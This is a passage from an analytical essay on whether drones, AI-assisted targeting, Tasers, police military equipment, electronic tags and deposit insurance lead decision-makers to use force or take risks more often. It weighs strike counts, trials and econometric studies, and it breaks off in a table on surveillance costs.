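The rules for authorising strikes also affect how often governments use force. American strikes in Somalia rose twelvefold between 2024 and 2025, which no change in the aircraft can explain. Under Biden, most strikes there had defended partner forces under attack. The Trump administration then let local commanders authorise strikes, according to the Long War Journal, and backed an offensive against Islamic State by the Somali region of Puntland. That offensive accounts for much of the increase, since at least 77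 of the 132 strikes that the Long War Journal counted in 2025 hit Islamic State. Because the rules were loosened at the same time, the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using the strike counts.

Approval procedures take up officials' time and leave a named person answerable for the result, so relaxing them can have the same effect as buying a cheaper weapon. In June 2016, Obama gave commanders in Afghanistan more leeway to attack the Taliban, and the number of weapons that American aircraft dropped there rose by 40 per cent that year.

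Governments will also risk pilots if they want to use force badly enough. In spring 2025, the United States carried out more than 1,100 strikes on the Houthis, many with jets from aircraft carriers. Just Security notes that this was more than all American strikes on jihadists in Yemen since 2002.

### How many strikes did drones add?

Drones carried out 489 of the 514 strikes that New America counted between 2009 and June 2016. Some of the drone strikes replaced attacks that the government would have made in another way, so drones did not cause 489 additional attacks.

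A large share of the drone strikes in Pakistan probably would not have happened without drones. Regular bombing by piloted aircraft would have risked the capture of American crews in a nuclear-armed country that was officially an ally. The other way to fight the same militants was a Pakistani ground offensive, which, by the figures Ord cites, killed more civilians per intended target. But Pakistan mounted its offensive anyway, so drones did not simply replace it.

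Yemen shows how much it matters which weapon drones replace. In Obama's first strike there, in December 2009, the United States fired cruise missiles carrying cluster munitions at what commanders thought was an al-Qaeda camp. The missiles hit a tribal settlement and killed 55 people, 21 of them children, according to the Bureau. New America lists two strikes in Yemen that year, neither by drone, which killed 41 civilians in total. The other 151 strikes it lists up to June 2016, nearly all by drone, killed 46 to 52 civilians. At that rate, it would take about 60 of these strikes to kill as many civilians as the average 2009 strike. This comparison depends heavily on one disastrous mistake, so 60 is far too high for an ordinary break-even figure, but it shows that replacing a few very deadly attacks can save more civilians than many added drone strikes kill.

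New America's totals also suggest that strikes can increase while total harm falls. Between 2009 and 2012, the number of strikes in the three countries rose from 57 to 106, while civilian deaths fell from about 100 to about 20. Drones carried out most of the strikes in both years, so better targeting is a more likely cause of the fall in deaths than the switch to drones. The size of the fall is also in doubt, because the Bureau recorded at least 89 civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2010, whereas New America recorded 14 to 19. The government admitted to 64 to 116 civilian deaths from Obama's strikes outside active battlefields up to 2015, whereas the Bureau counted 380 to 801.

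### What happens when other countries get drones?

The United States is one country with unusual enemies, so researchers have also compared many countries before and after they acquired drones. In *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Hung (2024) asked whether armed drones drew small states into more conflicts or kept them out. Hung used records of international crises from 2000 to 2020, with each entry covering a pair of countries in a given year. A crisis could be a threat, a show of force or an attack.

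Drone possession had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a crisis in a given year. The simplest model estimates an increase of 0.7 percentage points from a base of 3.8 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2 points. The result is therefore compatible with about 20 per cent fewer crises or about 50 per cent more, and the estimate from the model with more controls is even less precise. Hung suggests that drones may make some small states bolder and deter the enemies of others, so that the two effects cancel out.

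Nobody publishes reliable dates for when states acquired armed drones, so Hung counted a state as having them from the first time it used one in a conflict. That leaves out states that owned armed drones but never used them, which are the ones most likely to show restraint. The crisis data also cover disputes between states, so American strikes on militants in Pakistan could multiply without adding a crisis. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about the kind of force that the strike counts measure.

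Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied all 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. They compared each country's exposure to terrorism before and after it obtained drones, allowing for changes that affected every country in the same year. Armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. But governments may buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, so it might have subsided without them.

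If the finding holds, the added strikes prevented some harm, which should be weighed against the harm they caused. It would also help explain why a campaign can shrink as it succeeds. But it does not show how often the 18 governments used force, or how the strikes affected people living near the targets.

### More clashes between states, but milder ones

Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* argues that drones make confrontations between states more frequent but less likely to escalate. According to the MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, about 100 countries now have military drones, and their leaders will send a drone where they would not have sent a crew. A government that loses a drone is less likely to retaliate, because nobody has died or been captured.

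In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over its border from Syria. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The most obvious difference between the two cases is the pilot's death, but the jet was also more valuable than the drone, and its loss was much harder to deny.

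Lin-Greenberg found a similar contrast in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union or China shot down an American drone, Washington generally refused to acknowledge the loss, even after its rivals had put the wreckage on display. When they shot down a crewed aircraft, Washington often protested. In 1969, after North Korea destroyed a US Navy reconnaissance plane, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. But most of the protests went no further than strong language, so using a drone usually prevented a diplomatic quarrel rather than a war.

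The best-known quarrel followed the Soviet capture of the American spy-plane pilot Gary Powers in 1960, which wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. But with drones, Eisenhower might have ordered many more flights over Soviet territory.

In February 2018, Syrian air defences shot down an Israeli F-16 during a raid that Israel launched after an Iranian drone entered its territory. Although the crew survived, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response. This supports Lin-Greenberg's argument if danger to a crew is enough to provoke such a response. But Israel was already clashing with Iran and Syria, and might have hit back hard whatever it had lost.

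Experiments can remove some of these complications. Lin-Greenberg told officers, members of the public and teams in a wargame that an enemy had shot down one of their aircraft, and varied whether it had a crew. According to Hung's summary, wargame players who lost drones tended to stabilise the crisis instead of escalating it. In other experiments, participants chose how to deal with a foreign aircraft that had entered their airspace. Officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening piloted Su-25 attack jet, according to Alnajar's review of the book.

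Drones reduce retaliation after a shootdown but make shootdowns more common. Suppose a government makes 100 flights with crewed aircraft, its rival shoots down two, and the government retaliates after one of those losses. With drones it makes 200 flights, since officers in Lin-Greenberg's earlier experiment were about twice as willing to launch a drone strike as a bomber strike. If the rival is also five times as likely to fire, it shoots down 20 drones. The total number of reprisals then falls only if the government retaliates after fewer than one loss in 20, compared with one in two for crewed aircraft. These numbers combine answers about different imaginary crises, so they are only an illustration, but they show how large the drop in retaliation may have to be.

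Alnajar mainly objects that Lin-Greenberg never calculates such a total. The book measures how drones change single incidents, then offers policy advice as if it had measured whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg also concedes that drones shrink the range of peaceful settlements open to rivals, but leaves this out of the caveats to a suggestion that governments reconsider limits on drone exports. A total would have to include both the people the extra strikes kill and the wars that restraint avoids. Preventing one large war could outweigh the harm of many small strikes, but experiments on single incidents can't measure how likely drones are to prevent one.

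The book's case studies end in May 2022, so they give little or no attention to Iran's mass attack on Israel in April 2024 or to Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. In Ukraine, drones have become a cheap way to continue a major war, and any restraint after the loss of a single drone is irrelevant.

### Do drones make wars longer?

Armed drones have also spread far beyond the states in Lin-Greenberg's cases. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using them rose from 16 to 40 and the number of armed groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91. It argues that drones make civil wars longer, easier to start and easier for foreign governments to join.

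Their argument about how drones affect the start of wars is based on price. A commercial drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, against several million for a military helicopter, so a weak rebel group can now afford some air power. Drones also help governments watch for a rebellion and act early. One of the examples, the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, staged its first drone attack in 2019, eight years after the Syrian war began, so it is better evidence that drones help rebels keep fighting than that drones start wars.

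The argument about foreign intervention is closer to the one about the United States. Iran and Egypt have supplied drones to Sudan's army, and the United Arab Emirates has supplied them to the army's enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. None of these governments had to risk many of its own soldiers. Schwartz and colleagues also point to M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo that failed in 2012–13 without air support and captured two major cities in early 2025 with the help of Rwandan drones. But United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that Rwanda also had 3,000 to 4,000 troops in the area, so the drones added to an intervention that already put Rwandan soldiers in danger.

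Drones could lengthen wars by making it hard to move without being seen, so that attacks fail and the front stops moving. This fits the war in Ukraine but not the short 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Schwartz and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to whether both sides have drones and adequate air defences. However, they chose cases in which drones were already prominent, and measuring the effect would require comparing similar civil wars with and without drones. Even that comparison could be biased, because wars that outsiders expect to be long may attract more drones.

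Samuel Moyn, a historian and legal scholar, gives a different reason to expect longer wars. In *Humane* (2021), he argues that American lawyers and activists worked so hard to make war less cruel that they stopped trying to prevent or end it. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, for example, critics concentrated on torture. Obama banned torture and expanded drone strikes under legal rules, and the wars became easier for Americans to live with. Moyn takes this worry from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which a character says that if armies showed no mercy, people would fight only for causes worth dying for.

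Kaag and Kreps worry about a lower risk to a government's own soldiers. Moyn argues that fewer deaths among foreigners also make fighting politically easier. On his argument, reducing the harm per use in the total-harm formula increases the number of uses, because it makes force easier for a government to choose. The experiment by Alparone and colleagues supports the link between harm and political support, since people who read that drone strikes had often killed civilians supported a strike less.

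The strike record only partly supports Moyn. The American campaign in Yemen has continued on and off for more than 23 years with little public debate. But in Pakistan civilian deaths fell sharply and the campaign ended within a few years. Strikes in Somalia surged recently as the American government loosened its rules and stopped publishing casualty assessments, so a more humane way of fighting explains little of that increase. The lack of debate may also be due to how few Americans died. A campaign that spared American soldiers but killed many foreigners would test whether low American deaths or more humane fighting mattered more, if voters learned about the foreign deaths.

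### Strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025, the US military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean with 11 men on board, then killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. The attack began a campaign against boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs (Turse, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, 2026). By 30 November 2026, the military had disclosed 73 strikes (Inquisitr, *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat*, 2026). Another strike on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248 (CBS News, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*, 2026).

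According to KION, sources told reporters in late 2025 that MQ-9 Reaper drones had carried out most of the strikes up to then, and that crewed AC-130J gunships and fighter jets had carried out others. The White House said most of the missions used drones launched from Navy ships. Latin Times describes evidence that the military also used piloted aircraft and large drones that need a runway on land. The military has not published a breakdown by aircraft, so nobody outside it can say whether drones' share of the strikes has changed.

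A speedboat poses little threat to a gunship or a jet, so replacing either with a drone removes very little risk. The more important comparison is with the Coast Guard, which usually stops a boat and boards it. Boarding puts Americans close to the suspects, but normally nobody dies. The strikes have killed more than three people each, so harm rises even if every strike replaced a boarding that would have happened anyway and none were added.

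The availability of armed drones does not by itself explain the campaign, because the United States had had them for more than 20 years without using them on drug boats. What changed in 2025 was that the government declared itself in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and a classified Justice Department opinion treated drugs on the boats as lawful military targets. Many legal experts, and members of Congress from both parties, say the strikes are illegal. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, says every target meets the department's criteria. The opinion reduced the legal risk to the people who give the orders, which no aircraft could do.

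The drones may still have made the decision easier. They can watch a boat for hours, and a president who could only send boarding parties or do nothing might have ordered fewer attacks. But the campaign also used piloted gunships, so it could have gone ahead without drones. The campaign stopped from 21 June to 23 August 2026, according to *Timeline of US Strikes Against Alleged Drug Boats* (Doherty, 2025). To separate the effect of drones from that of the change in policy, researchers would need records of which boats commanders chose not to strike and why.

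### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Drones reduce the danger of carrying out a strike, and software that suggests targets reduces the work of preparing one. That work used to limit how fast an air force could fight. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in November 2023 that Israeli air forces had run out of worthwhile targets in earlier wars in Gaza, after attacking 100 to 200 a day for ten days in 2021 and for three weeks in 2014.

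One system, Habsora or "the Gospel", recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day. The military said it struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023.

In April 2024 Abraham described another system, Lavender, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

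The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the dispute is hard to settle.

Even if the officers are right, their account does not show how many strikes the software added, because they said commanders also changed the rules after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The army had previously allowed strikes on people in their homes only if they were senior enemy commanders. It then allowed them against junior fighters too, and accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each one. The army would have had little use for a list of 37,000 names under the old rules, but it would also have struggled to apply the new ones at that scale without a quick way to make the list.

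The Israeli army already had Habsora in the 2021 war, yet it attacked at about the same daily rate as in 2014, before the system existed. This suggests that the software alone did not produce the pace of 2023. But the 2021 war lasted only 11 days, so a shortage of targets had less time to slow the attacks. The daily numbers of targets that analysts proposed, approved and rejected, with and without the software, would be much more informative, and the Israeli military has not released them.

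## Do police, courts and banks take more of an action when it becomes safer for them?

Police forces, courts and banks publish more about their decisions than armies do. Some have also introduced a safer option for only some staff, states or offenders, so researchers can compare them with the rest. One police force randomly chose which shifts would carry a new weapon.

### A randomised trial of Tasers in London

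A Taser fires two small darts on wires and stuns its target with an electric current. Police forces usually justify it as a way to stop dangerous people without shooting them. Officers can also use it instead of wrestling with someone at close quarters.

The City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district, tested wider use of Tasers from June 2016 to June 2017. According to the University of Cambridge, whose criminologists ran the trial, researchers randomly chose 400 front-line shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts that had none. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents across the two groups of shifts. The researchers counted handcuffing, restraint and irritant spray as force, as well as use of the Taser.

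In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) found that officers carrying Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on the comparison shifts. Their colleagues without Tasers used it 19 per cent more often, and the rate for the whole police force was 23 per cent higher. Officers drew a Taser only nine times during the year and fired it twice. Most of the extra force must therefore have been force without a Taser, so officers were not simply using a safer tool more often.

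Ariel and colleagues think the sight of a Taser made suspects more aggressive and that officers responded with more force. They point out that assaults on officers doubled from three to six, while complaints fell from nine to five and injuries to suspects did not rise. But if Tasers had made no difference, chance alone would split nine assaults at least that unevenly about half the time. The complaints are also too few to be strong evidence.

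Alternatively, officers may have felt safer with a Taser on the shift and stepped in sooner or more firmly, which would be risk compensation. The trial cannot separate the two explanations, because suspects could see the weapons. Ariel suggests that officers should conceal them. A second trial with concealed Tasers would help, because a hidden weapon cannot provoke suspects but can still embolden officers.

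The Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the force had fewer than 700 officers and that those with Tasers go to more dangerous incidents. The second objection could explain part of the 48 per cent, because Tasers were assigned to shifts at random but officers were not assigned to incidents at random. It does not explain the overall 23 per cent rise well. If officers with Tasers had taken the worst incidents, their colleagues would have had easier ones, but those colleagues also used more force.

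### Tasers in Chicago

The Chicago police records are more numerous and cover a longer period. Until March 2010 only sergeants and field training officers had Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) compared patrol officers with sergeants working alone, who had Tasers throughout, before and after the change. They used 36,112 reports from 2005 to 2015, which officers must file after using force.

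Those reports show why an officer might prefer a Taser.

| Force used | Share of incidents with an injured officer | Share of incidents with an injured suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, such as pepper spray or a police dog | 26.0 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| Taser | 16.5 per cent | 36.9 per cent |
| Major, such as punches or batons | 53.6 per cent | 41.0 per cent |

Officers use Tasers and pepper spray in different situations, so the weapon does not account for all of these gaps. The reports also lack information on how serious the injuries were. Still, the Taser looks safer for officers than pepper spray or major force, but for suspects it looks safer only than major force.

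In the first two and a half years, patrol officers used force about 10 per cent more often than they would have if their use of force had followed the same trend as the sergeants', though this estimate is only marginally significant. The increase combines about 0.52 extra Taser incidents a month per 100 officers with a fall of about 0.24 in other kinds of force. So a little under half of the new Taser incidents replaced other force, and the rest were additional. The replaced force was mostly minor or intermediate, and major force did not fall significantly.

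Injuries to suspects did not change significantly, either per incident or in total. Officers were hurt in a smaller share of incidents, but there were more incidents. If the number of incidents had stayed the same, the lower injury rate would have meant about 0.17 fewer officers injured a month per 100. The estimated fall was 0.08, which implies that the additional incidents offset about half of the reduction. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the true offset could be much smaller or larger.

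In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and required officers to requalify. The training now included material the manufacturer had added since the first round, on the medical dangers of Tasers and officers' personal legal liability for excessive force. Taser incidents among patrol officers then halved. Ba and Grogger estimate that total use of force after this change was about 14 per cent lower than it would have been without Tasers, and that officers used both milder and harsher force less often.

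That second estimate is weaker than it looks. Patrol officers used force about as often after the retraining (2.63 times a month per 100 officers) as before they had Tasers (2.59), while the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03. The estimated fall depends on the assumption that patrol officers' rate would otherwise have risen like the sergeants'. But sergeants also used Tasers less after the retraining and may have used other force instead, which would make them a poor comparison. The safer conclusion is that total use of force rose when patrol officers first got Tasers and then returned to about its old level.

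Ba and Grogger could not test the effect of the retraining because it reached everyone at once. But the timing suggests that reminding officers what they stood to lose made them more selective. If so, the department had restored some of the deterrent that the weapon had removed.

### Did Tasers prevent shootings?

Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, report that Chicago's change of policy did not reduce the use of firearms. Their earlier paper shows that this finding is uncertain. It estimates that firearm use fell by roughly a third after the retraining, with a margin of error that runs from a very large fall to a rise of about a fifth. Shootings are rare, and even 733 firearm incidents over 11 years are too few to rule out a worthwhile effect.

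Officers choose a Taser over a gun when a training exercise lets them use either. In an experiment that Ba and Grogger describe, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers fired their guns at a potentially lethal attacker, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. On the street, they seldom have that choice. Dymond (2022), in *Technologies, tools, and TASERs*, explains that a Taser has a shorter range than a gun and sometimes fails, so police guidance often tells officers not to rely on it where lethal force would be justified. In a survey of 244 American police agencies, 2 per cent ranked the Taser alongside deadly force. Most ranked it with baton strikes, and the rest with bare hands.

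Recorded Taser use in England and Wales, which includes cases where the officer only drew or aimed the weapon, doubled between 2018 and 2021 and has since stayed near 33,000 a year, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). Part of the rise came from better recording. Police there shot at people in 2 to 13 incidents a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025*. Nearly all of the 17,500 extra Taser uses must therefore have replaced something milder than a gun, or nothing at all. In one force there that Dymond studied, more than half of the people officers shot with a Taser were unarmed.

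Rates per incident can hide an increase in the total use of force. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007. About five incidents involved lethal force in each of those years, so the lethal share fell from 1.9 to 1.1 per cent only because the total grew.

Tasers may not reduce total injuries if police use force more often. The National Institute of Justice's *Less Lethal Technology Conducted Energy Devices* describes a comparison of 13 American agencies, in which the seven that used Tasers had 40 per cent fewer injuries to suspects than the six that did not. If that is a rate per incident, use of force would have to grow by 67 per cent for total injuries to stay the same. In Washington it grew by 74 per cent, but nobody has shown that Tasers caused that growth, and crime or reporting may have changed in those two years.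 Money may also have influenced some of the more favourable research. Dymond cites a review in which studies with links to the manufacturer had nearly 18 times the odds of concluding that the device was safe.

There is some evidence that Tasers replace guns in some encounters. Hatz, Monroe and Eck (2024), in UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force*, studied American appeals courts that changed how strictly they limited Tasers. These changes, apparently towards tighter limits, were associated with more fatal police shootings. Tighter limits increase the legal risk of using a Taser, so some officers may have used a gun instead. However, Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023), in *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, found many cases in which having a Taser led officers to shoot someone they otherwise would not have shot. This could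 happen if an officer moves close enough to use a Taser, the darts fail, and the officer is then within reach of a knife.

### Military equipment for American police

Whereas the Taser changed the risk to officers, the federal 1033 programme changed what police departments pay for equipment. Under the programme, the military gives away surplus goods, from armoured vehicles and assault rifles to socks, and departments pay only for shipping, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration said that militarizing the police reduces crime*.

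In 2017 economists published two papers that presented the scheme as a success. Bove and Gavrilova estimated that a 10 per cent increase in military aid cut crime by about 6 offences per 100,000 people. According to the summary in *Replication data for: Peacekeeping Force* (2019), Harris and colleagues found fewer citizen complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests, with no increase in offender deaths. The Justice Department cited both papers that year when the Trump administration lifted the Obama administration's limits on the scheme.

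The economists used a list of dated shipments to work out what each department had held in each year. That method fails if items leave the list when a department returns or loses them. Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, compared the 2014 list with more detailed later records. Equipment had vanished from some inventories, and in others it had appeared during a period when departments could not obtain it, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study*. With the better data, Gunderson and colleagues found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

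Lowande (2020), in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, reached the same conclusion with a different method, using 3.8 million archived inventory records. More than 15,000 items disappeared from the inventories in a typical quarter, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety*. Lowande treated the Obama administration's recall of certain weapons and vehicles as a natural experiment, comparing departments that lost equipment with places that escaped the recall for reasons unrelated to policing. The departments that lost equipment saw little or no change in violent crime or officer safety.

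The same faults undermine earlier findings that military equipment makes police kill more people, because those studies used the same kind of records. There is therefore little evidence on whether free equipment leads police to use more force. Most of the dispute was about crime, and nobody in it counted how often departments sent out armoured vehicles or armed teams. The recall removed only some classes of equipment, which departments may have hardly used. It also tested the effect of losing equipment rather than getting it, and a department that has built a tactical unit may keep sending it out after giving back a vehicle.

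### Do electronic tags replace prison?

An electronic tag lets a court confine people to their homes or track where they go. It costs much less than a prison cell, and a judge risks less political blame for tagging someone than for releasing them without supervision. If judges tag people who would previously have gone free, this is called net-widening.

Measuring the effect of electronic tags requires a guess at what would have happened to each person without them. Criminologists first faced this problem when studying other alternatives to prison. In *Community Service Assessed in 1976* (1977), Pease and colleagues examined cases in which English courts considered community service but chose another sentence. Those sentences suggested what offenders given community service might have received instead. Pease and colleagues concluded that only about half of the people doing community service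 would otherwise have gone to prison.

Bales and colleagues (2010) studied more than 5,000 medium- and high-risk offenders with tags in Florida and estimated that about one in three would have been in prison without the tag. That makes about two added uses for every prison term replaced. Total hardship for offenders would then rise only if a tag did more than a third as much harm as the prison term it replaced. A tag can mean lost jobs, fees and confinement at home, but most people would probably put its harm well below a third of that of a prison term of equal length. If so, total harm could fall even if most of the tags were added uses.

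That estimate relies on the judgement of people who work in the system. Comparing tagging with going free is also too harsh, because many of the other two-thirds would have been under some kind of supervision anyway. Tags also cut the risk that offenders would fail under supervision by about 31 per cent, which should be counted as a benefit. But a tag adds new rules, and breaking them can send someone to jail who would not otherwise have gone.

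Rivera examined that risk in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, a study of Cook County, Illinois. Cases there reached judges more or less at random, and some judges used electronic tags more than others, so similar defendants received different treatment. Tagged defendants missed fewer court dates and committed fewer minor crimes than those who were released without a tag, but they faced more new cases for violating the terms of their release. They had better outcomes in court than people held in jail and did less serious harm afterwards. Rivera concluded that tags are an adequate substitute for detention but may not be worth imposing on defendants who would otherwise go free. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013) used the same method in Argentina and found that people released from tagging were much less likely to be arrested again than people released from prison.

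National totals are harder to interpret. Aebi and colleagues (2015) found that European countries put more people under community sanctions between 1991 and 2010 while their prison populations also grew, and concluded that the sanctions had brought more people under the control of the criminal justice system. Community sanctions include probation and unpaid work as well as tags. In the United States, the Vera Institute of Justice (2024) estimated that the number of adults wearing tags or using similar devices rose almost fivefold between 2005 and 2021, to about 255,000. Over the same years, the number of people in prisons and jails fell from about 2.2 million to 1.8 million. These figures don't clearly show that tags replaced imprisonment, because the pandemic emptied many cells and about 100,000 of the monitored adults were migrants supervised by the immigration authorities.

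The order in which officials decide can limit net-widening. When Sweden introduced tags in the 1990s, courts first sentenced an offender to up to three months in prison, and only then could the offender apply to serve the term at home. England's early-release scheme of 1999 applied only to people already in prison. Neither scheme could tag someone who would otherwise have gone free, unless judges passed more prison sentences because they expected the tag to soften them. In American pretrial cases, the judge chooses among release, a tag and jail at the same time, so nothing stops the judge from tagging someone who would otherwise have been released.

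### Insured banks

Deposit insurance protects savers if their bank fails. Its purpose is to stop runs, in which frightened savers withdraw their money and bring down banks that might have survived. But it also creates moral hazard in the strict sense, because savers no longer have to care how the bank uses their money, and this makes risky lending cheaper for the bank's owners.

Suppose a bank's owners put in 5 and savers deposit 95, all of it insured. The bank can make safe loans that earn 2, or risky loans that are equally likely to earn 10 or lose 10, and so earn nothing on average. If the risky loans fail, the owners lose only their 5 and the insurer pays the other 5. The owners' average profit from the risky loans is therefore half of 10 minus half of 5, or 2.5, which is more than the 2 they would earn from the safe loans.

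The example also shows how two common rules work. If regulators require the owners to put in 10, the owners bear the whole loss, so their average profit from risky lending falls to zero and safe loans become the better choice. The owners switch to safe loans once their stake exceeds 6. The insurer can also charge for the risk. It expects to pay 5 half the time, so a fair premium is 2.5, which cancels the owners' average gain from risky lending.

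The closest thing to an experiment comes from the United States before federal deposit insurance. Between 1908 and 1917, eight states set up deposit insurance schemes that covered state-chartered banks but not nearby national banks. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) compares the two groups. When farm prices rose during the First World War, insured banks took on more risk and drew deposits away from uninsured rivals. Savers had discouraged risk-taking by moving their money out of risky banks, and insurance ended that. Farm prices collapsed after the war, and all the state funds eventually failed.

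Banks also took more risk after later expansions of deposit insurance. Ioannidou and Penas (2010) found that after Bolivia introduced deposit insurance in 2001, banks made more loans that their own staff rated as risky, and more of those loans later went bad. In October 2008 the United States raised the insured limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor. Lambert and colleagues (2017) found that banks that gained many insured deposits moved further into risky commercial property loans than banks that gained few. The shift was largest where owners had little capital at stake, as in the example.

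The worst American case was the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The trouble started when interest rates rose above what the lenders' old mortgages paid, which made many of them insolvent. Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, and regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open. Their owners had nothing left to lose, and insurance let them keep attracting deposits and gambling with them for years. The clean-up cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

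Whether deposit insurance does more harm than good depends on the country and the period. More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance started in 1934, and only nine failed in 1934. The government had already closed many of the weakest banks by then, so insurance explains only part of the drop. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit insurance made a banking crisis more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous and where governments had freed interest rates but had weak legal and supervisory institutions.

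Countries that fear a crisis may be the ones that adopt deposit insurance, which would exaggerate its effect on risk. Anginer and colleagues (2014) therefore compared the same banks in good years and bad, using more than 4,000 banks in 96 countries. Generous insurance was associated with more risk before the 2008 crisis and less during it, when it calmed savers. The harm in normal years was larger than the benefit in the crisis, though good supervision reduced the harm. By contrast, Gropp and Vesala (2004) found that European banks took less risk after governments introduced explicit insurance. They argue that savers had previously assumed the state would rescue everyone, and that once the limit was written down, large creditors realized they could lose money and started watching the banks again.

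A bank with a profitable future also has more to lose by failing. Keeley (1990) found that American banks with more market power held more capital and looked safer to their uninsured creditors. Keeley argues that deposit insurance caused little trouble for decades because limits on competition made bank charters too valuable to risk losing. Once competition reduced that value, owners had less reason to avoid risk.

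In 1991 Congress ordered regulators to act early as a bank's capital fell and to charge riskier banks higher insurance premiums. The premium rule was weak from 1996 to 2006, when more than nine in ten insured banks paid nothing because the insurance fund had reached its target size. Any restraint on risk-taking in those years had to come from capital rules and supervisors.

### Which cases lost the most?

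The cases differ in what researchers could measure, so the offsets are not on one scale.

| Case | Comparison | Did use rise? | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasers, City of London | 400 random shifts with a Taser, 400 without | Yes, force up 23 per cent | Unknown, because few people were hurt |
| Tasers, Chicago, before retraining | Patrol officers and sergeants | Probably, by about 10 per cent | Roughly half of the gain in officer safety; no gain for suspects |
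| Tasers, Chicago, after retraining | The same | No | None for officers; still no clear gain for suspects |
| Military equipment | Departments that kept or lost recalled items | Nobody measured it well | Unknown |
| Electronic tags, Florida | Officials' view of the likely sentence | Yes, about two added tags per replaced prison term | Probably below 100 per cent |
| Deposit insurance | States, countries and banks with more or less cover | Yes, more risky lending | Above 100 per cent where supervision was weak |

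Banks lost the most, and their case comes closest to the conditions in Trammell's model. Fear of losing depositors had restrained them, and their lending can keep growing because an insured bank can always attract more money. A police officer meets a limited number of resisting suspects in a shift, which may be why force in Chicago rose by a tenth rather than severalfold. Courts see more defendants, and their use of tags has spread accordingly.

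Decision-makers gave too little weight to the harm to outsiders in every case where researchers could observe it. Chicago officers' injuries fell while suspects' injuries did not, and insured banks passed their losses to the fund. Making decision-makers bear some of the consequences again reduced the extra use. Retraining reminded officers that they could be sued, and capital rules made bank owners lose their own money first. Sweden left the consequences for judges unchanged and instead allowed electronic tagging only after a prison sentence. This limits added uses directly, without requiring an estimate of how strongly judges respond to those consequences.

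## Has automation led to wider surveillance?

When surveillance becomes cheaper, it can grow much more than the use of Tasers or electronic tags can, because a phone network or street camera can monitor everyone who uses or passes it.

### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what the FBI would pay to follow a suspect's car day and night. A covert team uses five cars to cover every road the suspect might take, because a single car is easy to spot or lose. Each car carries an agent, who costs about $50 an hour. With a GPS tracker, two agents spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, and the data plan costs about $40 a month. Tracking the suspect's phone through the phone company takes only a request and a fee.

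| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
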